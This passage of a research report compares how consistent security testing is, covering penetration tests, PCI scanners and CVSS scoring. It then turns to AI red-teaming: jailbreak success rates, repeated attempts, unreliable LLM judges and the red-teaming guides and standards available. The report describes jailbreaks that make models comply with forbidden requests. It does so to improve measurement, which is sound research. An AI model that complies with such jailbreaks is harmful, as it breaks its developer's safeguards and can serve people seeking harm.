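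The teams also disagreed about the source of one of iSEC's findings, a number that could grow too large for the memory reserved for it. Baluda and colleagues traced it to a Microsoft library rather than TrueCrypt, but still recommended fixing it.

Baluda and colleagues also criticised the first audit for describing its methods in too little detail to reproduce most of its findings precisely. They could not fully verify one finding, even though Junestam and Guigo had answered questions about their work. Publishing a report therefore doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check the audit.

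Automated tools did not help much. Coverity, a commercial program that looks for errors in source code, detected none of the 11 issues from the first audit, although it could not process the bootloader, which needed a compiler from the 1990s. Baluda and colleagues ran three such tools on TrueCrypt's source code, and every potentially critical warning was a false positive. The tools evidently did not detect the flaws Forshaw found either.

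The TrueCrypt case shows that a professional team can miss a serious flaw in code it was hired to review. It can't show how often audits miss such flaws, since TrueCrypt is only one program and people kept examining it partly because its anonymous developers had aroused suspicion.

### Sellers' accounts of second tests

Testing firms often tell stories of a second test that contradicted the first. In AppSec Labs' *The Previous Test Found Nothing. We Found Account Takeover*, Erez Metula describes a client whose previous tester had reported only minor problems and who did not expect a second test to find anything. Metula's team found ways to steal data, tamper with users' identities and take over the administrator's account.

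The story is plausible, but it is weak evidence. Metula names neither the client nor the other firm and doesn't say how many flaws his team found. He also doesn't say whether the two firms had the same scope and access, or how much time passed between the tests, so the client may have changed the application in between. He contradicts himself about the earlier report, describing it both as having no findings and as listing minor ones. Most importantly, he sells security tests, so he would have had little reason to publish the story if his test had merely confirmed the first.

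Bos (2025), in *Apples, Pears, and Oranges*, says that buyers can receive very different quotes for the "same" test because some firms run a few automated scans while others try to break in and see how far they can get. This agrees with what the British interviewees said about exploitation, but Bos works for TrustedSec, a testing firm that sells the thorough method he recommends. Cyver, another vendor, argues in *Why two Pentests of the same app rarely produce the same results* that an application can behave differently in different environments and that different results don't make either test wrong. That is true to an extent, but a firm could also use it to excuse missing a flaw that it should have found.

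Some clients don't want the most thorough test. Tomas' Laboratory's *Rubber Stamp from a Big Name or Real Security?* (2016) describes a client who chose a well-known firm because its name would make the result easier to sell to the client's own customers. Some of the British providers said that clients only wanted a box ticked. Such clients have little reason to pay for a second test, so contradictions between firms may often stay hidden.

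### Would a trial of several firms settle the matter?

Strahan (2020), a co-founder of the Australian testing firm Volkis, doubts that a client can learn much by giving the same system to several firms. He imagines two testers who each report 5 vulnerabilities. One found all 5 in a fairly secure system, and the other found 5 of the 25 in a very insecure one. Their clients get reports of the same length and are equally happy.

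A trial on one shared target would expose that difference, but Strahan objects that it is expensive, that one tester may be lucky or unlucky, and that the firm may send someone else next time. A dishonest firm could use its one good tester for the trial and give the later work to new graduates. He makes the same objection to testing firms on a practice system with known flaws, which he says banks and larger companies used to do. He also doesn't think clients can judge quality from a firm's logs, which can run to gigabytes and mostly show that the tester was busy.

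The results from the university network suggest that he is right about luck. If two firms had each sent one of those ten professionals, chosen at random, one firm would have found at least twice as many valid flaws as the other in 19 of the 45 possible pairings, even though both drew on the same pool of people. With that much variation, a client would need about 18 tests from each firm to detect reliably that one finds 50% more flaws than the other. At $10,000 a test, that would cost $360,000. The estimate is rough because it rests on ten people and one very large network, but few clients could afford even a fraction of that amount.

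This is a strong argument against choosing a firm by a single trial, but a much weaker one against studying how consistent firms are, because the luck of the individual tester is part of what such a study would measure. Researchers would also avoid most of the other obstacles. They could use open-source applications, as Doyensec did, so no client's secrets would need protecting. If they posed as ordinary customers, as the researcher who hired the seven freelancers did, the firms would not know to send their best people.

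Such a study would need at least two tests from each firm, ordered under different names and run on fresh copies of the same application. The researchers could then compare the overlap between two reports from one firm with the overlap between reports from different firms. If the two overlaps were about the same, changing firms would help a client little more than asking the same firm for a different tester.

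## Whether written methods and certification make results more alike

Every firm in the British interviews had its own method, so there are few chances to see what a shared one would change. A direct test would have several testers examine the same system, some with a written method and some without, and compare how much the reports overlap within each group. The studies below come close to that in different ways, and concern three documents narrower than a full testing manual: a checklist for web applications, the rules for scanning online shops that accept payment cards, and the instructions for rating severity.

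### What a checklist settles

The OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) is a free list of requirements that a secure web application should meet. Elder, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course*, describe a graduate course at North Carolina State University that they built around version 4.0.1. The standard has three levels. Level 1 is the minimum for any application, Level 2 suits most applications and should cover all that handle sensitive information, and Level 3 is for critical systems. A client who orders a Level 1 test therefore specifies much more than one who orders "a penetration test".

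Each requirement also carries a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of weakness. Two testers who fail an application on the same requirement can therefore give the finding the same label, which makes their reports easier to match.

The standard's requirement 2.2.1, for example, limits automated password guessing to 100 failed attempts per hour on a single account and lists acceptable defences, such as growing delays between attempts or a CAPTCHA. But it doesn't specify which login forms to test, how to send the attempts or what proof to put in the report. Elder, Shu and colleagues stress that testers have to adapt the requirements to each system. One tester might try only the main login page and pass the application, while another finds an old login form for mobile phones that has no limit.

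A checklist also lets a tester record the requirements that the application passed, whereas an ordinary report lists only the flaws the tester found. If a second tester then fails the application on a requirement that the first one passed, the two really do disagree, and the client can ask which is right.

### Testing from a list and testing by judgement

In systematic testing, a tester writes test cases in advance and works through them, while in exploratory testing the tester decides what to try along the way. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, compared the two on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost 4 million lines of code. They derived 131 test cases from ASVS for the systematic test and pooled the findings of 62 students from the course for the exploratory test.

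| | Systematic | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 37 | 185 |
| Of these, more severe | 32 | 165 |
| Injection flaws | 5 | 119 |
| Login and identity flaws | 13 | 10 |
| Categories of the OWASP Top Ten covered | 9 | 7 |
| Average found per hour by student teams | 0.69 | 2.22 |

The OWASP Top Ten lists the most critical kinds of risk to web applications. One of its categories is injection flaws, which let an attacker insert commands into an application through its input fields.

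The totals are a poor comparison because so many people contributed to the exploratory one. The hourly rates are fairer because student teams used both methods, and each average covers 12 results. By that measure, exploratory testing was about three times as fast. But the students did the exploratory testing at the end of the course, when they knew more about security and had already spent months with OpenMRS. The exercise also lasted only three hours, and one team expected exploratory testing to slow down once a tester had tried everything they could think of.

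The two lists of findings were quite different. Based on the published counts, about 24 of the 37 systematic findings were also among the 185 exploratory ones, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.12. The highest possible index for lists of these lengths was 0.2. More tellingly, 62 people following their own judgement missed about 13 flaws, a third of those found with the checklist. Nearly two thirds of their findings were injection flaws, which are popular with testers and quick to demonstrate.

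Neither set of numbers measures how much two testers agree when they use the same technique. The closest evidence is the spread in the teams' hourly rates. *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (Elder, 2021) reports that exploratory testing had the widest spread of the four techniques, and suggests that differences in experience may partly explain it.

Teams varied less in systematic testing, which follows a checklist, than in exploratory testing, but they also found fewer flaws per hour on average. The margins of error that Elder, Zahan and colleagues publish imply a standard deviation of about 0.24 flaws per hour for systematic testing and 0.85 for exploratory testing, or roughly 34% and 38% of the respective averages. In proportion to what they found, the teams differed almost as much with the checklist as without it. This estimate is rough, and it concerns how many flaws the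 teams found, not which ones.

### The checklist decides what turns up

Elder, Zahan and colleagues were repeating work that Austin, Williams and a co-author published in 2011 and 2013, which compared the same techniques on three other medical records systems. The earlier results pointed in the opposite direction.

| Application | Systematic: flaws found (per hour) | Exploratory: flaws found (per hour) |
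|---|---|---|
| OpenEMR | 63 (0.55) | 12 (0.40) |
| Tolven eCHR | 36 (0.94) | 0 (0.00) |
| PatientOS | 37 (0.55) | 1 (0.07) |
| OpenMRS (2022) | 37 (0.69) | 185 (2.22) |

The rates in the last row come from the student teams alone. In the earlier work, six people spent a combined 30 hours on the exploratory test of OpenEMR, and one person spent about 15 hours on each of the other two applications, Tolven and PatientOS. A single tester who finds nothing in 15 hours may be the wrong person for that application, so those two exploratory results are weak evidence about the method.

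Austin and Williams's list for systematic testing had 137 test cases, 58 of which checked whether the application kept proper logs of what users did. Testing with it uncovered 136 flaws in the three applications, 99 of which concerned logging. The later list had 131 test cases, but only 5 covered logging, and they uncovered 3 such flaws in OpenMRS.

Two firms could both test systematically, from written test cases of the same length, and deliver reports with little in common. A shared checklist should bring their findings closer, but only on the points it covers. A client can learn almost nothing from the label "systematic" without seeing the list.

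### Rules for counting and confirming

Elder, Zahan and colleagues also wrote down rules for deciding which alerts were real and which described the same vulnerability. Using these rules, they reduced 787 correct alerts about OpenMRS, raised by two scanners that attack a running application, to 23 distinct vulnerabilities. In the earlier work, the same kind of scanner was reported to have found 732 vulnerabilities in two applications, apparently because Austin and Williams counted almost every correct alert as a separate vulnerability. A paragraph of instructions can remove the difference between 23 and 787, which is far larger than most differences between testers in this field.

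People who follow such rules mostly agree on whether an alert is real. In a study by Elder, Zahan and colleagues, two reviewers independently judged the alerts from each of two scanners. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.97 for one scanner and 0.78 for the other.

Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. For a third tool, which reads source code, the reviewers gave the same verdict on 98.3% of the alerts, but kappa was 0. One reviewer accepted every alert and the other rejected 12 of 693, so two people who accepted alerts at those rates without reading them would have agreed just as often. Anyone who compares testers by a single agreement statistic should therefore also ask for the raw percentage.

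After the OpenMRS developers looked at the exploratory findings, the researchers removed five that nobody could reproduce. They also merged three that students had found on different pages, because all three came from one shared search function, a link that only someone who knew the code could have seen.

### Rules for scanning online shops

The payment card rules, PCI DSS, are a stronger test of regulation because they require merchants to order a scan of their systems every quarter from a company on an official list of approved vendors. Most small online shops never face an on-site audit, so their compliance rests on this scan and a questionnaire they fill in themselves. A scanner can check 31 of the 340 questions in the longest version of the questionnaire.

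The council's guide for scanning vendors is fairly specific about what they must test for and which flaws mean automatic failure. A merchant must repair flaws that reach the usual CVSS threshold of 4.0, and some others regardless of score. To join the approved list, a vendor must pay a fee and pass a trial on a test site, supervised by the council.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested whether payment card security certificates are reliable. They built an online shop called BuggyCart from software that real merchants use and planted 35 vulnerabilities in it. A remote scan could detect 29 of them, and the rules required merchants to repair 26 of those. The researchers then bought or tried out six scanning services as ordinary customers. They repaired only what each service required and rescanned until it certified the shop. They could not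 name the vendors because some forbid customers to publish test results.

| Scanner | Approved by the council | Price | Flaws detected (of 29) | Flaws gone when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner2 | yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 21 |
| Scanner1 | yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 10 |
| Scanner4 | yes | $495 a year | 17 | 10 |
| Scanner5 | yes | $250 a year | 16 | 13 |
| Scanner6 | no | $59 a quarter | 16 | 9 |
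| Scanner3 | no | $67 a month | 7 | 3 |

Scanner4 uses Scanner1's equipment, so their results are identical, though their prices are very different. The last column includes a few flaws that disappeared because the researchers fixed something else.

The approved scanners agreed closely with one another. They include three separate products, and the published results give Jaccard indices of 0.76, 0.81 and 0.94 for the three pairs, higher than almost any other figures for different tools in the scanner literature. Scanner2 found everything that the other two found.

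All six services also failed to report seven flaws that the rules required merchants to repair. These were two SQL injections, a cross-site scripting flaw, the missing limit on password attempts, the acceptance of very short passwords, the crash reports that the shop showed to visitors, and the sending of customers' login details without encryption. The unencrypted login details should have meant automatic failure. Only Scanner2 found any of the eight flaws planted in the shop's own code. It found two, including a weakness that lets another website submit forms in a customer's name.

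The scanners sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests each, many of them attempts to trigger these flaws. They probably failed for the usual reasons, such as crawlers never reaching the right page. Two of the vendors also sell specialised website scanners, which missed the same flaws. Two free programs did slightly better. ZAP caught one SQL injection, and w3af reported the unencrypted login.

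The high agreement probably has more to do with how easy the flaws were to detect than with the approval process. Scanner6, which is not on the approved list, overlapped with the three approved products by 0.68 to 0.74. Most of the flaws that the scanners found were errors in the server's configuration, such as an expired certificate or a database open to the internet, and any competent product can check for those.

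The scanners agreed much less about what a merchant had to repair, although the rules are clearest on that point. All six reported that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database. Only Scanner2 and Scanner5 required the researchers to fix this, while the other four listed it as a minor observation and certified the shop. When the three indices for the approved products are calculated from the flaws gone by the time of certification instead of the flaws detected, they fall to 0.48, 0.62 and 0.77. Five of the six services broke the guide's rules by certifying the shop before all the required repairs had been made.

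Rahaman and colleagues argue that vendors have an incentive to be lenient, because a strict vendor may lose customers who are frustrated at failing. The council could correct this because it controls the list of vendors. It told the researchers that it warns or removes vendors when customers complain, but a merchant who passes too easily has no reason to complain.

To see whether real shops had the same problems, the researchers built a low-impact scanner and checked 1,203 websites that accept cards for 17 of the flaws. They found that 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, and some banks may not check the reports that merchants send them. One flaw also contributes heavily to the total, since 63% of the sites loaded scripts from elsewhere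 without checking that they were unaltered.

These findings cover products from 2019, when PCI DSS 3.2.1 and version 3.1 of the scanning guide applied. The sample included only four of the 97 approved vendors listed at the time, and two of those four used the same scanner.

### A written procedure for severity

CVSS is the most detailed of the three documents. An assessor answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and whether a user must act first. A published formula turns the answers into a score. According to the version 3.1 specification, scoring is "intended to be agnostic to the individual and their organization", so different assessors should get the same result.

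Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested whether CVSS produces consistent ratings by asking 196 people who use it at work to rate four vulnerabilities from written descriptions. In two of these, a victim opens malicious content, once in the Chrome browser and once in Adobe Acrobat. For Chrome, about 70% of the raters classified the attack as network and 30% as local. For Acrobat, about 60% chose local and 40% network. The majority matched the official guidance both times.

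Two raters chosen at random would agree about 58% of the time on Chrome and 52% on Acrobat, compared with 50% if they answered by tossing coins. Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 for full agreement and close to 0 for random answers, and found 0.33 for Chrome and 0.21 for Acrobat.

Assessors can disagree on one question and still give a flaw the same severity rating. If a flaw gives an attacker full control once a user opens a file, CVSS scores it 8.8 when the attack vector is "network" and 7.8 when it is "local", and both scores are rated high. Wunder and colleagues chose questions and flaws that experienced assessors had said cause arguments, so their figures overstate disagreement on a typical flaw.

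In a repeat test nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same problems again, and 68% of them changed a severity level. Each person had rated four problems, so 68% is presumably the share who changed at least one of their four ratings. If every rating were equally likely to change, about one in four would have changed. No new information had appeared, so the changes came entirely from the raters.

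More experience with CVSS would not obviously help. Whether people answered correctly depended more on the question than on their years of work or their knowledge of the manuals. About 30% of the participants had never read the CVSS documents. Although 85% thought CVSS ratings were inconsistent, 80% considered the system useful.

The organisations that publish official scores also disagree. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to be the main source, but hundreds of companies and other bodies can now issue CVE numbers and score the flaws themselves. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) found that 194 of 266 such bodies (73%) typically differed from the NVD on at least one of the eight scoring questions. In the paper's regression data, the final score differed for about 61% of the nearly 44,000 flaws that both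 the NVD and another body had rated.

Zhang and colleagues also grouped flaws that the same organisation had described in identical words and that shared a flaw type and affected product. Microsoft gave flaws in the same group different scores in 75 of 159 groups, and Cisco did so in 4 of 41. Companies reuse standard phrases, so flaws with the same description may really differ. Still, the gap between Microsoft and Cisco suggests that some organisations apply the same written procedure much more consistently than others.

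*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, gives a more hopeful result. Its severity ratings come from a scoring system that adds ten questions about AI agents to the newer version of CVSS. One person made the original ratings. Eight others then practised on two examples and answered the same questions, and a formula turned their answers into severity levels. The result matched the original level in 111 of 120 ratings.

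The practice examples, and the fact that the raters never chose a level themselves, may explain some of this agreement. But the study had no comparison group without practice, and levels agree easily if most of the threats are similarly serious. The study does show that a written procedure can produce consistent ratings under good conditions. Doyensec's review of the two AI testing platforms is consistent with this, since the severity ratings afterwards matched on all seven shared findings.

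For a written method to make results more alike, everyone also has to use the same one. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares CVSS with three other systems for ranking the same vulnerabilities and finds agreement no better than chance, with kappas between −0.01 and 0.01. Some disagreement is expected because the systems measure different things. One of them, for example, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon.

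### What each kind of rule can change

Two reports on the same system can differ in scope, how much of that scope was covered, whether the findings are valid, how severe they are rated, and which flaws the testers happen to discover. Rules on methods and certification affect different items on this list.

| Kind of rule | What it can make more alike | What it leaves to the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed scope and access | Which systems, accounts and pages testers may examine | Where they look first and when they stop |
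| Checklist | The minimum that everyone checks, and the labels for findings | How to test each point, and everything not on the list |
| Counting and confirmation rules | The number of findings and the share that are real | Which flaws are there to count |
| Severity procedure | The rating of a flaw that both testers found | Assumptions about the system around it |
| Approval of testers or tools | A minimum of skill on the approval test | Performance on any other system |

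Rules for counting and confirming findings have the clearest effect for the least effort. Rules for rating severity come next, if assessors practise on the same examples. The evidence for approving scanners and certifying testers is disappointing. The approved card scanners missed the most important flaws, and two thirds of Silent Signal's job candidates with a well-known qualification failed a simple filter.

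No rule in the table deals directly with discovery, the largest source of difference between human testers. The ten professionals on the university network worked to the same brief, but their reports barely overlapped. A checklist might have helped more of them find the simple flaws that only one reported, but it would have done little to help them find the flaws that someone found by following a hunch.

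A shared process may not be enough to make results alike. Elder (2021) describes an interview study by Votipka and colleagues, who compared outside hackers with companies' own software testers. The two groups followed a similar process for finding vulnerabilities but got different results, probably because their experience differed.

### Is some of the variation useful?

Votipka and colleagues also concluded that a variety of experience improves the overall result. Results from OpenMRS support this, since leaving out any one of the techniques or tools would have missed between 4 and 588 vulnerabilities. If a common method made all testers search the same way, a second test would find little that the first had missed.

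A shared checklist can make two testers' reports look more reliable even though the client learns of fewer flaws. In the earlier example, two testers each find 10 of a system's 20 flaws at random. Together they find about 15, with a Jaccard index of 0.33. If both instead spend half their time on the same checklist, which reveals the same 6 flaws to each, and each then finds 4 of the remaining 14 at random, the index rises to about 0.56, but together they find only about 13 flaws.

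The client would do better to pay for only one run through the checklist. If the first tester works as before and the second spends the whole time looking for flaws the checklist doesn't cover, finding 8 of the 14, the pair finds almost 16 flaws, with an index of about 0.15. This assumes that exploring is as productive as working through a list, and the studies of medical records systems have conflicting results on that.

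Some variation in severity is legitimate too. Zhang and colleagues asked the NVD and several scoring bodies why their scores differed, and one answer was that both scores could be right. A company that distributes an operating system with extra protections enabled may fairly rate a flaw lower than the vulnerable program's developers do. NVD analysts, who often lack such details, may assume the worst case. A penetration tester who knows the client's network may also have good reason to depart from the public score, and forcing the tester to copy it would make the report more consistent but less accurate.

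Buyers have good reason to want consistent results. A company that wants to know whether its security has improved since last year needs two reports it can compare, and so does an auditor who has to choose between a pass and a fail. If the number of findings depends mainly on who did the test, a shorter list this year doesn't show that security improved. Differences between testers are useful only to a client who pays for several tests and combines the results, and few do.

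Whether variation helps therefore depends on what the report is for. When a client pools several reports to fix as many flaws as possible, different findings are useful. When one report decides the outcome, clients benefit from picking the most lenient assessor. In 2019, a merchant who chose Scanner1 over Scanner2 had to fix 10 flaws instead of 21 and received a certificate that served the same purpose.

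A contract can reduce the conflict between the two aims by handling them separately. It can require every tester to work through the same list, record what passed, apply one counting rule and state the assumptions behind each severity rating. Those parts of the report would be comparable from year to year. The contract can also reserve a fixed number of days for exploratory testing, whose results the client would treat as additional discoveries and leave out of any comparison.

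## How consistent AI red-teaming results are, and what a standard could fix

A penetration tester who finds a default password can log in with it again the next day, but a red-teamer who gets a language model to write something its developer has forbidden may get a refusal when repeating the same request a minute later. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so one request can produce many different responses. A weakness in a model is therefore often a rate, such as misbehaving on 1 try in 100.

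It is also harder to tell whether an attack on an AI model has worked. A penetration tester who has logged in as an administrator can prove it, but people can disagree about whether a response is harmful. Red-teamers collect thousands of responses, so they often have another language model, called a judge, decide. Two red teams' results can therefore differ for all the reasons that penetration testers' results do, and also because the teams counted tries differently or used different judges.

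### One model, two success rates

Suppose a model complies with each of 100 forbidden requests on 1% of tries, and every try is independent. A team that sends each request once would report a success rate of about 1%. A team that sends each request 100 times and counts it as a success if any try works would report about 63%, because the chance that all 100 tries fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Both results are correct, but the first is the share of tries that succeeded and the second is the share of requests that succeeded at least once. Researchers use "attack success rate" for both.

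Teams can also disagree about whether a weakness exists. If two teams each try one of these requests 100 times, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of them sees it succeed. The table gives the same calculation for other weaknesses and for a shorter test.

| How often the model misbehaves | A team sees it in 15 tries | Two teams disagree after 15 tries each | A team sees it in 100 tries | Two teams disagree after 100 tries each |
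|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 try in 1,000 | 1.5% | 3% | 10% | 17% |
| 1 try in 100 | 14% | 24% | 63% | 46% |
| 1 try in 20 | 54% | 50% | 99% | 1% |
| 1 try in 5 | 96% | 7% | 100% | 0% |

Teams that make more tries will still disagree, but about rarer weaknesses. They can avoid most of this disagreement by reporting how many tries succeeded. If the true success rate is 1%, a team that makes 100 tries will see 0, 1 or 2 successes 92% of the time. Two teams that report "0 out of 100" and "2 out of 100" have compatible results, but they would contradict each other if they reported only "not vulnerable" and "vulnerable".

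A reader cannot convert between single-try and repeated-try success rates without knowing how the successes are spread over the requests. A second model might always comply with 1 of the 100 requests and never with the other 99. Its success rate would be 1% with one try per request, the same as the first model's, but it would still be 1% with 100 tries per request, compared with 63% for the first model.

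*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an unequal comparison in published research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Huang and colleagues reported that their new method succeeded on 89% of requests to a version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for an established method. But the new method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the established method had only one. A request that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to calling one drug better than another because more patients survived two years on the first than survived three years on the second.

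Chouldechova and colleagues also looked at a study by Chu and colleagues that compared 17 jailbreak methods. In that study, a small version of Llama 2 complied with 31% of 160 unaltered requests when asked once, and the best method reached 88% when allowed about 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request 50 times and reached 83%, though the comparison is rough because they used a different judge and settings. Most of the other methods in the original study scored below 60% on that model, so repeated attempts may explain much of what looked like skill in attacking.

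These models are old, and current ones may refuse far more reliably. The arithmetic still applies to any model whose responses vary, and it matters more as failures become rarer, because a team that tries each request only once on a very safe model will usually see no failures.

The choice of requests also affects the result. Chu and colleagues wrote theirs to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten about political activities and judged that only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied with it. They considered seven borderline and two harmless. The list also included a question about how adult websites' subscriptions work. A model that answers such questions will get a high attack success rate without having done anything wrong.

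### How reliable the judges are

A judge can make two equally safe models look different. If a share α of a model's responses is harmful, and the judge catches a share t of those and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the reported success rate averages tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both produce harmful responses half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second model.

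This happened in one jailbreak study, where the judges often mistook Claude 2.1's own harmless way of responding for compliance. The researchers rarely saw such mistakes with other models.

False alarms accumulate over repeated tries, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a team that tries each request 100 times will report a success rate of about 63% for a model that never misbehaves.

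*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that false alarms from judges are a serious problem. The researchers attacked four open models with 100 requests from a public benchmark, using five attack methods. People then read 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. One attack, which made up to 10,000 tries per request, had the highest reported success rate in one comparison but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

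They then gave four other judges a sample of 2,746 responses, half of which the human readers had labeled harmful. The judges' average accuracy was 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures), compared with 50% for random guessing.

The judges look less accurate on this sample than they would in ordinary use, because it contains only responses that one judge had already flagged. That leaves out most of the plain refusals, which any judge would classify correctly. But a success rate counts flagged responses, so false alarms among them matter a great deal.

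Using several judges did not solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. Three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time when all the other judges were wrong. Because these judges make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Other recent studies are more favourable to judges. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports that on a balanced set of 80 examples, two automated judges agreed with three human readers at least as well as the readers agreed with one another. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, on about 3,150 responses in ten languages. The judges rated 417 and 478 of these unsafe, or about 13% and 15%. On a separate set of 300 responses,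 GPT-4o rated 150 unsafe and human readers rated 136 unsafe.

In Korean, GPT-4o flagged 34 responses and Claude flagged 49. Even similar totals wouldn't show that two judges flagged the same responses. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compares judges response by response and finds that every pair agrees more than chance would predict, but the correlations are only moderate. The researchers therefore report their results under several judges.

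The studies probably disagree mainly because some contain more borderline responses than others. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) shows how much borderline responses can affect agreement. One person labelled 618 responses without seeing the verdicts of an automated grader, which had judged each response five times. The person agreed with the grader on 79% of responses when its five judgements were unanimous. When they were split, agreement fell to 56%, which was no better than chance given how often each reported a breach.

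That person counted 494 breaches, compared with 402 in the automated labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the opposite error, so a reader can't correct every published success rate by scaling it down. The evidence of undercounting is weaker because it comes from one person's judgments of responses that the researchers chose partly for being difficult.

People also need a shared definition of harm before they can agree. The readers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. They also counted partial compliance with many caveats. A team that worried only about practical damage would have reported a lower rate from the same responses. Readers who shared the written definitions were fairly consistent. The outside readers had to pass a quiz on ten examples before starting, and when the researchers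 checked 90 of their assignments, they agreed with the readers on whether the response was harmful 95% of the time.

Tools that automate the whole test also have to judge whether each attack succeeded. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) compares four free scanners that attack language models. They misclassified up to 37% of attacks. The tested versions date from the second half of 2024 and the scanners have probably improved since, but two such tools could send a model identical requests and still produce very different reports.

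### Several institutes, one model

Government AI safety institutes from several countries have tested the same models together. In the first exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) asked its American, British and Singaporean members to run three public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B. The benchmarks measure ability, so the exercise was not red-teaming, but it shows how much results vary even when the questions are the same and have known answers.

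On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% correct, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, although Singapore and the United States had used the same worked examples in their prompts. The three teams then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the limit on response length and to how their software extracted the final answer. Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 6.5 points to 1.6.

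The British and American teams had published margins of error of 0.6 and 0.5 points. These margins cover only chance variation within one team's method, so a reader could not have predicted from them that the two teams' results would differ by several points.

A reading-comprehension test gave a larger gap, which remained after debugging. The British team scored the model at 73.3, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the American team at 82.7. The American team had spent more time writing detailed instructions for the model, and nobody can say how much effort is correct. The same question arises in red-teaming, where a team that works harder on its attacks will usually report a less safe model.

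*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) describes the network's second exercise, which was closer to red-teaming because it tested safety in several languages. Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, wrote in a summary that the lessons included that scoring is inherently subjective, translations are imperfect and automatic grading has limits.

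The third exercise tested AI agents, while the earlier one had used conversations. According to UK AISI, the British institute, the highest pass rates in any language were about 57% for one model and 35% for another, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise. The institutes caution that the exercises also differed in models, topics and amounts of data. Even so, a buyer who sees "passed 99% of safety tests" should find out which tests were run.

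These exercises are a best case for consistency, because experts from the three institutes met weekly to coordinate during the first one. Nobody appears to have published a test in which several red teams or firms examine the same model independently and researchers compare their findings. There is therefore as little evidence on the consistency of whole firms in AI red-teaming as in penetration testing.

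There is some reason to expect little overlap between the findings of different AI red teams. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, describes red-teaming as a "bespoke activity" whose prompts vary from one exercise to the next. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a team's assumptions and tools limit what it can find. In its example of a red team testing a bank's security, lockpicks help the team test the building but may arouse suspicion if it is testing whether employees can be tricked.

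### The guides and standards so far

By late 2026 red-teamers had several guides to choose from, but the international standard on the subject was still unfinished.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers the model, the software around it, the wider system and how people use it. OWASP calls the guide a primer and promises more practical documents. One of these, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, appears on OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page with an eight-phase method. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, reported in July that it was open for public comment. OWASP has also written criteria for choosing a supplier.

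The Japanese government's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025) divides red-teaming into three stages, from planning to reporting. An annex gives examples of what a team should deliver at each stage, which could make reports easier to compare even if teams find different things.

In April 2025, ISO/IEC, the partnership of two international standards bodies, registered a technical specification on red-teaming AI systems, numbered 42119-7. Its planned scope includes definitions, risks, objectives and methods for planning and carrying out a test. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, still lists it as an approved work item, which is an early stage. A companion document on assessing text-generating systems, 42119-8, is meant to cover red-teaming, the interpretation of results and documentation. ISO/IEC reports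 that a working group has prepared a draft, and InDiplomacy (2026) describes the document as a proposal from Singapore, announced in April 2026. An overview of AI testing in the same series was published in 2025. It supports traceable and repeatable testing, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, but red-teaming is covered in a separate part.

The table compares OWASP's 2025 guide with the rules for penetration testing.

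| What two teams could do differently | Rules for penetration testing | OWASP's guide to AI red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model (who attacks, how, and what counts as damage) | The contract sets the systems, accounts and dates | Each organisation models its own threats and sets the scope |
| Number of attempts | Rarely an issue, because a working exploit usually works again | Recommends several attempts per prompt, with 15 as an example |
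| Deciding whether an attack worked | The tester exploits the flaw, or someone else reproduces it | Each organisation defines success; automated checks and human review |
| Reporting | CVSS scores from a published formula, though many firms use their own scales | Evidence for each finding, and four severity levels as a general guide |
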